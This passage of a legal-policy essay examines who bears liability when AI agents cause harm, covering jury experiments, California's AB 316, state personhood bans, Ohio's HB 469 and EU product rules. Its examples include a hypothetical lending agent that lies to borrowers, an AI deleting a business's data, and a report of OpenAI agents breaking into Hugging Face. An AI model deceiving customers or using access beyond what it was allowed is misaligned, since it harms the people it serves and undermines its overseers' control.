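*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what a jury would do. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases, including one about a leaked manuscript and one about an AI system that deleted a business's data. After some training in how the law defines fault, participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

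At first, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm (37–40% of verdicts) than when it had not (10–16%). One participant shifted blame away from Z Inc., the company that deployed the AI system, giving the system 65% of the fault for the deleted data and adding, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc." Another participant instead gave the AI system a smaller share because the company was responsible for teaching it.

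When participants could no longer blame the AI system, its share of the blame often did not go to the deployer, as it should have if the system merely stood in for the deployer. Three participants who started with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript illustrate the possible outcomes.

| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
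| One participant, second time | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
| Another participant, second time | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| The remaining participant, second time | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI system, the victim or the user ended up with some of its share. That figure includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, as in the table's third row. In 27%, the victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would give them, as in the last row. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to Elish's "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility.

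This matters for victims because their own share of the fault normally reduces their damages. It also complicates the idea that keeping AI systems off the verdict form would restore the deployer's full liability. When the AI system was removed, the deployer's share rose in two of these three verdicts and fell in the third. Only one participant gave the deployer the entire share that the AI system had held.

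The study has some limits as a guide to displacement. Everyone could blame the AI system in their first answer but not in their second, so the second may reflect the first. A group whose form never listed the AI system would have given a better comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also treated the developer and deployer as one company, reasoning that the two can settle their shares by contract, so the results do not show how jurors would divide fault between the lender and the lab.

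In the last round, the researchers taught participants rules with thresholds at which a small change in a party's share of the fault can greatly change what it pays, and gave them a live calculator that showed the amounts. Few participants changed their verdicts enough to cross a threshold. If real jurors behave similarly, a court could not count on them to notice that an AI agent has no money and shift its share of the fault to a company that does.

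### Complicated companies and named culprits

A developer's corporate structure can also reduce the blame it receives. Knight and Goldstein (2026), in *Ambiguous Actorhood*, showed 802 Americans versions of a news story about tax evasion at a fictional financial firm, Fincorp. On a five-point scale, average blame for Fincorp was 4.62 when it evaded the tax itself, 4.22 when a subsidiary did, and 3.94 when the evasion happened in a joint venture with a complicated structure.

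Participants rated each company separately, so Fincorp's rating did not have to fall when other companies were also blamed. Each of the other companies also received less blame than Fincorp had received alone. Knight and Goldstein conclude that blame shrinks overall instead of moving to the other companies. That depends on how one counts, because the ratings of two companies still add up to more than the rating of one. But in practice each company responds to the blame that it faces, and each faced less than Fincorp did when it acted alone.

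Complexity seems to reduce blame partly by confusing people. Participants found it harder to say who was responsible as the structure became more complicated, and those who read about the joint venture also thought the tax evasion was less serious. Even when Fincorp was named as the target of the tax authority's investigation, participants blamed it about 11% less in the joint venture than when it acted alone.

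The story did not involve an AI system, but the result applies readily to the structures that lawyers have proposed for AI agents. If the lab licensed its model through a subsidiary to an A-corp that sold loans for the lender, people would have to understand the roles of four companies and an AI agent before they knew whom to blame. The effect might be weaker there than in the experiment. Knight and Goldstein point out that tax evasion has no identifiable victims, and that people may try harder to find a culprit when a wrong does. Blame also stayed high throughout the experiment, so complexity reduced the blame on Fincorp but did not remove it.

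A company can similarly reduce the blame it receives by naming a culprit. *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals* (Jago and Pfeffer, 2018) found that people judge an act more harshly when an organisation does it than when a person does. In one experiment, 176 college students read about five offences at local businesses, such as a data breach and a false claim that food was organic. Some read that the business was responsible and others that an employee was. All could then sign what they were told was a real petition to fine the business. Support for a fine averaged 77.5% when the story named the business and 65.9% when it named an employee. The suggested fines were also smaller when it named an employee, at 5.91 instead of 6.88 on a scale where 10 meant $1,000 or more.

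The students who read about an employee also thought the offences less unethical, which partly explains why they were more lenient. In an interview for *We're Willing to Excuse Bad People But Not Bad Companies* (Binns, 2020), Pfeffer was asked what a company in trouble should do. He hypothetically suggested identifying a few guilty employees, because "presumably the blame would be less".

An AI agent could be even more convenient for a company to blame than an employee, since it will not sue for defamation or talk to reporters. But blaming it may not earn the company the same leniency. People seem to forgive individuals because they see them as fallible and less powerful than organisations, and they may not extend that sympathy to a product the company sells. Jago and Pfeffer did not test this. Even with an employee to blame, about two-thirds of responses favoured fining the business.

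More information can also shrink the discount. In another of their experiments, people judged a harmful use of pesticide much more harshly when an organisation was responsible than when a person was (5.30 against 3.66 on a seven-point scale). The difference was no longer significant when the story added that only two people had been affected, or that a supplier had sent the wrong pesticide and accepted the blame. People seem to rely on assumptions about companies mainly when they lack facts. They learn many more facts at a trial than from a headline, so naming a culprit may help a company more with the public than in court.

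### From blame to a developer's conduct

Attracting less blame will make a developer less careful only if the blame would have had legal, commercial or political consequences for it. The experiments provide better evidence about some of these consequences than others.

The participants' answers resemble jury verdicts most closely, since jurors also hear a story and divide fault. But each participant answered alone after reading a paragraph or two, while real jurors deliberate together and hear lawyers for each side argue that the other is at fault. The lender's lawyers would describe the agent as unpredictable, and the customers' lawyers would show that nobody had read its conversations. Deliberation might correct a juror who let Z Inc. off entirely, or it might spread that juror's view to the others. Criminal juries, however, don't divide fault, because they decide separately whether each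 defendant is guilty.

It is harder to predict from these results whether developers would lose customers, because none of the experiments tested whether people would stop buying. Blame for the AI system might not help the developer, since a lender that blames only the model still has a reason to buy a different one. The deployer is more likely to benefit, because it can announce that it has replaced the model and carry on.

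Jago and Pfeffer's petition is the nearest thing to political pressure, since the students thought they were taking a real step towards a fine. But it took less effort than organising a campaign or changing a vote. Experiments also give participants a list of parties to judge, which the public does not get. Many people who hear that a chatbot cheated borrowers may never learn which lab trained it, and so would not think to blame the lab, whatever they believed about the chatbot. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the developer severely once the story mentioned it, so whether news reports name the lab could matter more than whether they describe the AI system as having a mind.

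None of these studies measured what a developer does when people blame its AI system. Carro and Lagnado, and Nyilasy and colleagues, acknowledge that they recorded what people said rather than how they behaved, and their participants were observers, not managers of AI companies. Knight and Goldstein leave open whether complicated structures encourage companies to misbehave. They cite research by Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde as evidence that public reactions to tax avoidance have changed companies' later behavior, which makes it plausible that blame can influence a developer too. Akey and Appel measured companies' conduct directly, but the factories they studied faced a change in legal liability, not in public opinion.

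A study could compare how labs responded to incidents that news reports blamed on the model with how they responded to incidents blamed on the company. It could record how soon each lab retrained or withdrew the model and whether the same fault came back. Labs now disclose enough incidents to begin such a study, but they also write many of the first accounts of what went wrong, which gives them some influence over whom news reports blame.

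## Laws that stop developers from blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred AI labs from defending themselves in civil cases by arguing that their model acted on its own. The law, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, began as Assemblymember Maggy Krell's bill AB 316. The Assembly's final vote on the bill was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote to urge the governor to sign it (University of San Diego, 2025). The institute argued that AI has no insurance or bank account, so victims who could blame only the AI would get nothing, and developers who did not expect to pay would have little reason to be careful. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot escape a lawsuit by blaming the dog, and the institute wanted the same rule for AI.

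### AB 316, clause by clause

The law is short enough to read in a minute, and AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) reproduces all three clauses.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), this definition is broad enough to include search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models.

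Clause (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reads the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, from the lab that trained the model to the business that customised it and the one that deployed it. A deployer cannot use this defence even if it knew little about how the model worked.

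Under clause (c), a defendant can still raise any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The Senate added this clause on 2 September 2025. In May, TechNet, a technology industry group, had complained that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so could make companies strictly liable. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. It said the bill only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

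The boundary between clauses (b) and (c) is unclear. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) predicts that some defendants will argue that an AI system acted unforeseeably, an argument it says the bill "seeks to foreclose". Yet clause (c) expressly still allows evidence about foreseeability. A court could reconcile the two by refusing to treat an AI system's autonomy as an excuse in itself, while letting a company show that it took reasonable care and had no reason to expect this kind of harm.

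The same analysis gives the example of a company called XYZ that skips several safety tests on its navigation software to save money. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, XYZ can't defend itself by saying that the software "decided" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to prove that XYZ designed or tested it badly.

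### The lender's customers sue in California

Suppose the lender's customers sue in California for their $10 million. The lender cannot defend itself by saying that its agent chose to lie. It could argue that the lies were unforeseeable, but published incidents of agents misbehaving weaken that argument, and nobody at the lender read the agent's conversations.

A claim for fraud would be harder, because the customers would have to show an intent to deceive, which AB 316 does not supply. The Assembly committee raised this problem without answering it. It also wondered whether the owners of a "rogue" AI system would argue that the system had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers sometimes argue about employees. The lender might say that it had authorised the agent to make sales but not to lie. This differs slightly from saying that the agent acted autonomously, so clause (b) may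 not prevent it. The argument should still fail, because an employer is usually liable for lies that a salesperson tells to make sales.

The lab has stronger defenses. It could argue that its testing was reasonable and that the lender should have supervised the agent. It could also rely on an older rule, under which California courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial losses against a company that had no dealings with the victim. If the court applied that rule, the lab would pay nothing, without needing to mention the agent's autonomy.

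If both companies were liable, the customers could recover their full losses from either one. California makes defendants jointly and severally liable for economic losses, the only kind these customers suffered. For harms such as pain and distress, each defendant pays only its own share.

Developers might use clause (c) to get around clause (b) if the law began to recognise companies run by AI. If the agent ran an A-corp, or one of the AI companies that Delaware is considering, the lab could offer evidence of that company's fault, as clause (c) allows. No court has considered this, and a judge might well see it as the defence that clause (b) forbids. California could prevent this by excluding entities run by AI from clause (c).

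No court appears to have published a ruling that applies section 1714.46, so its limits are still unsettled. The section does not apply to prosecutions. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on the same day. According to Baker Botts, it focuses on intentional misconduct, which would be hard to prove against a lender whose staff did not know about the lies.

### States that deny AI systems personhood

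Other states have tried to stop companies from blaming AI by denying that an AI system can be a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* lists three that have passed such laws and six that have considered bills. (Hoel and Aguirre put the number of states with laws at four or more.)

| State | Measure | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law of 2022 | In force |
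| North Dakota | Law of 2023 | In force |
| Utah | Law of 2024 | In force, but under challenge in court |
| Oklahoma | Bill | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri | Bill | Approved by a House committee, then died when the 2026 session ended |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Still in a House committee, and unlikely to pass in 2026 |
| Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington | Bills | Pending when the Regulatory Review listed them in 2026 |

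The first three laws prohibit AI personhood but don't establish who pays when an AI system does harm. Some of these measures were not mainly about AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and three months later a state representative introduced a bill to ban personhood for a range of nonhuman things, including AI, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all used the same eleven categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

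Oklahoma's bill was more directly about liability. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that nearly all of the state's AI bills failed that year, after President Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Maynard did not think the order applied to the personhood bill, which did not regulate how businesses used AI. He blamed the Senate, where many bills got stuck. In Missouri, fear of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money helped defeat AI bills, according to the website ungovr.

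A ban on personhood would stop a court from ordering the lender's agent to pay in place of the lender. It would not block the defence that AB 316 removes, because a company doesn't have to call a machine a person to argue that it broke the chain of causation. The ban might not stop an A-corp either, because the legal person in an A-corp is the company, not the agent.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

Ohio's bill goes further than the laws already in force because it also assigns liability. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's director or manager, which would rule out an A-corp. It would also void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican who introduced the bill, told Evans (2025) in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that courts should be able to find that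 a human had done wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

Responsibility for harm would usually fall on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether they had used it properly or misused it. A developer would be liable only if a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions caused the harm, or if somebody proved the developer negligent. Claggett said companies should not take the blame for misuse if their software was sound.

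The bill would make the lender responsible for the $10 million, apparently even if it had supervised the agent carefully. A court might still require some fault, because a later section treats poor supervision as possible negligence, which would hardly matter if the lender were liable anyway. The lab would pay only if the customers could show that a tendency to lie was a design defect or that the lab had been careless.

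That could be very difficult. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, told Evans that product liability law generally doesn't cover software because software is not tangible property. Ohio's product liability law also excludes purely economic losses, the kind the lender's customers suffered. Scott thought extending product liability to software would significantly burden any software company and might be prohibitive for developers who give their work away. TechNet nevertheless called the bill's liability rules "an existential risk" for developers, which is hard to reconcile with how much the bill leaves to users.

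The bill's drafting adds to the uncertainty. An "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, so a customer could argue that the lab was an owner and responsible for everything the agent did. A court would probably reject this, because the bill has a separate and narrower rule for developers. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that a system's creators neither programmed nor anticipated, which fits the agent's lies. But Strohacker (2025) notes in the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, that the term appears nowhere else in the bill, so it is unclear whether unanticipated behaviour counts as a defect.

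HB 469 could recreate the problem of a defendant with no money, because users are often poor. In Weil's example of the agent that steals identities, the bill would make the user responsible. If the user had no savings, the victims would have to prove a defect or negligence against the developer, much as they would if the law held the agent responsible.

Companies could also still use subsidiaries. Victims could reach a parent company only by showing one of three things:

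- Someone had intentionally given the subsidiary too little capital in order to avoid paying damages.
- The company had used its structure to hide or deflect liability.
- The parent had directly controlled decisions about the AI system while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

A lender that put its agent into a subsidiary with $50,000 might escape liability if no one could prove it intended to avoid claims. Another provision could help some victims, because it bars companies from using the ordinary protections of Ohio company law to evade responsibility for direct harm by AI. It is unclear which provision would prevail.

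Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said it would close a loophole that lets companies deploy an AI system and then disown its actions. That is a fair point about deployers, but the bill would barely change the lab's position.

Ohio's House Bill 469 had three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*, 2025). A year later, Ford (2026) reported in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that eight AI bills were waiting in the same committee and that the state was unlikely to pass major AI rules before its December deadline.

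### Protection for developers in Missouri

Missouri's bill shows how a law against blaming AI can protect the companies that develop or deploy it. The Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* copied much of Ohio's wording and would void any attempt to blame an AI system "solely". But a developer or deployer that followed the state's standards for managing AI risk would face no punitive damages or criminal liability, even for gross negligence. Where the state had no standards, a company could instead follow a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

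There is a reasonable case for rewarding companies that follow good standards, and Horder supports the reasonable-procedures defence on similar grounds. That defence depends on whether the company's procedures were good enough for the risk it faced, whereas Missouri's version would have protected a company for following a general framework, regardless of what its own tests had shown about its model.

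Read literally, one sentence in the text meant that wrongdoing by the developer would not make *the developer* liable. The drafters presumably intended to write "deployer". A House committee approved the text by 10 votes to 0.

### Whether the bans are premature

Tony Rost, of an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review that these measures settle a scientific question by legislation. Several declare that AI systems are not conscious or sentient, without distinguishing today's systems from later ones or setting a date or procedure for review. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But in a survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30% for the chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

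Rost also worries that officials might stop asking about the inner states of AI systems once the law had answered the question. Rost compares this to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred America's public health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%, even though the amendment did not ban such research. Rost concedes that the analogy is loose, because none of the AI bills restricts research funding.

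Rost proposes that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. Either way, the bans would keep companies from shifting liability onto AI in the meantime. Rost overstates the danger by calling the laws permanent, since a legislature can repeal them, but the bans' supporters would lose very little by accepting the proposal.

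AB 316 regulates what a defendant may argue and takes no position on whether an AI system is conscious or could be a person. A state that is mainly worried about companies escaping liability therefore does not need to declare anything about sentience. A finding on consciousness would not settle legal personhood either, because companies and some rivers are legal persons without being conscious.

### Europe's new rules for defective products

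The European Union's approach is to make it easier to sue developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products.

Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is a product, and its developer is a manufacturer who is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for that behaviour. The maker of Matthias's elevator therefore could not escape liability just by showing that nobody had programmed the elevator to strand people.

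The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. So if a European country made AI agents legal persons, a developer could not reduce what it owed a victim under the directive by pointing to the agent's share of the fault. AB 316 has no equivalent rule.

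Manufacturers keep some defences. In most cases, they can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a good deal for AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

The larger limitation is that the directive excludes purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. A family whose child had died after talking to a chatbot might have a claim under it, but the lender's customers and Jake Moffatt would not.

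In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with claims like theirs. It covered lawsuits based on fault, in which many national laws allow compensation for financial losses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The lender's customers would therefore have to prove both fault and causation without that help, under the ordinary law of whichever country they lived in.

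Neither directive proposed to make AI systems legal persons. In that respect, the option of electronic personhood from 2017 has come to nothing.

### The Law Commission on AI personality

Britain has no equivalent of AB 316, and its law reformers have been more willing to discuss personhood. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission described legal personality for some AI systems as a potentially radical way to fill gaps in liability, but made no recommendation. The Commission thought current systems were probably not advanced enough to justify the change, but that AI was developing fast enough to make the question worth considering now.

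The Commission saw arguments for and against giving AI systems legal personality. A system with legal personality could be held liable for harm that the law could not attribute to anyone else, and developers might innovate more if they faced less risk of liability. But developers could also use such systems to shield themselves from liability. Encouraging innovation this way is hard to separate from shielding developers, because both reduce their risk of liability. Whether that reduction is a benefit or an abuse depends on whether the developer could have prevented the harm.

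### What companies have argued in court

AB 316 assumes that companies want to blame their AI systems. In the best-known cases they have mostly argued something else. Schneier collects several examples, which point in different directions:

| Dispute | The company's argument | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, over a boy's suicide | Its chatbot's words were speech, and it was a service, not a product | Legal category |
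| OpenAI, over a boy's suicide | The claims would restrict protected speech, ChatGPT came "as is", and the boy had got round its safeguards | Legal category, its terms and the user |
| xAI, in a case in Colorado | Its chatbot Grok's outputs were protected speech | Legal category |
| Google, over alleged defamation in Minnesota | Its AI system had only summarised the web | Other people's websites |
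| Google, in Munich | Nobody should trust an AI summary without checking it | The reader |
| Air Canada, over a fare | Its chatbot was responsible for itself, as the tribunal understood the argument | The AI |

Only Air Canada's argument blamed the AI. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) cites it as an attempt to use the autonomy defence and reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with that defence. The Legislature's final analysis acknowledges that nobody had tested the defence in court, and that companies had relied on free speech, on the victim's failure to prove negligence or a defect, and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. AB 316 itself leaves all these arguments available.

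The Character.AI case shows how much can depend on the legal category. If the company had won on both arguments, the mother might have had no claim left. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither, but she was deciding only whether to dismiss the case early, not whether Character.AI was liable.

In its November 2025 answer to Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI put more emphasis on the user's role, pleading that Adam, who was sixteen when he died, had misused ChatGPT. This argument could matter more to a victim's family than one that blames the AI, because it could reduce their damages. If real jurors behave like those in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, AB 316 may push some blame towards the people it is meant to protect. Ohio's bill would go further in the same direction, because "mere misuse" would not make a developer liable without proof of negligence or a design defect.

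Schneier thinks the industry wants AI output to count as human speech when rights are at stake and as "the machine's own doing" when something goes wrong. The cases support the first claim better than the second. When Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI published an apology under Grok's name, but it blamed a code update that it described as independent of the model. xAI thus attributed the failure to software it had changed, not to a choice by Grok.

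Companies have good commercial reasons not to blame their own products. A lab that told a jury its model was uncontrollable would frighten its customers, and might be admitting that the model was defective. But blaming the model could become harder to avoid as AI agents do more without instructions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had no careless user or reader to blame. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, US senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

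### The laws and the four routes

Most of these measures concern civil claims, so they affect who pays damages more than who is found guilty of a crime. They have less influence on what jurors think. Under AB 316, for example, a lab's lawyers cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but they can describe the same behaviour to jurors to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

| Law | Attribution of guilt | Money | Prosecution | Public blame |
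|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 (in force) | No effect | Companies cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence, but victims must still prove their claims | No effect | Jurors may still hear about the AI's behaviour |
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah (in force) | No effect on companies | A court cannot make the AI pay instead of a company, but the laws do not specify who pays | The AI cannot be a defendant | No direct effect |
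| Ohio's HB 469 (in committee) | No clear effect on companies | The user or owner pays, and the developer pays only for defects or negligence | The AI cannot be a defendant | Calling a system "aligned" would be no excuse in court |
| Missouri's bill (reported dead) | Companies that followed standards would escape criminal liability for negligence | Similar to Ohio, with no punitive damages for companies that followed standards | Neither the AI nor a compliant company could face charges for negligence | Blaming only the AI would have no legal effect |
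| EU Product Liability Directive (from December 2026) | No effect | The developer pays for defects, whoever else was at fault, but not for purely financial loss | No effect | No direct effect |
| England's present law | A company may escape if only its agent knew | The AI cannot be sued, but a company may argue that it broke the chain of causation | The AI cannot be a defendant | No direct effect |
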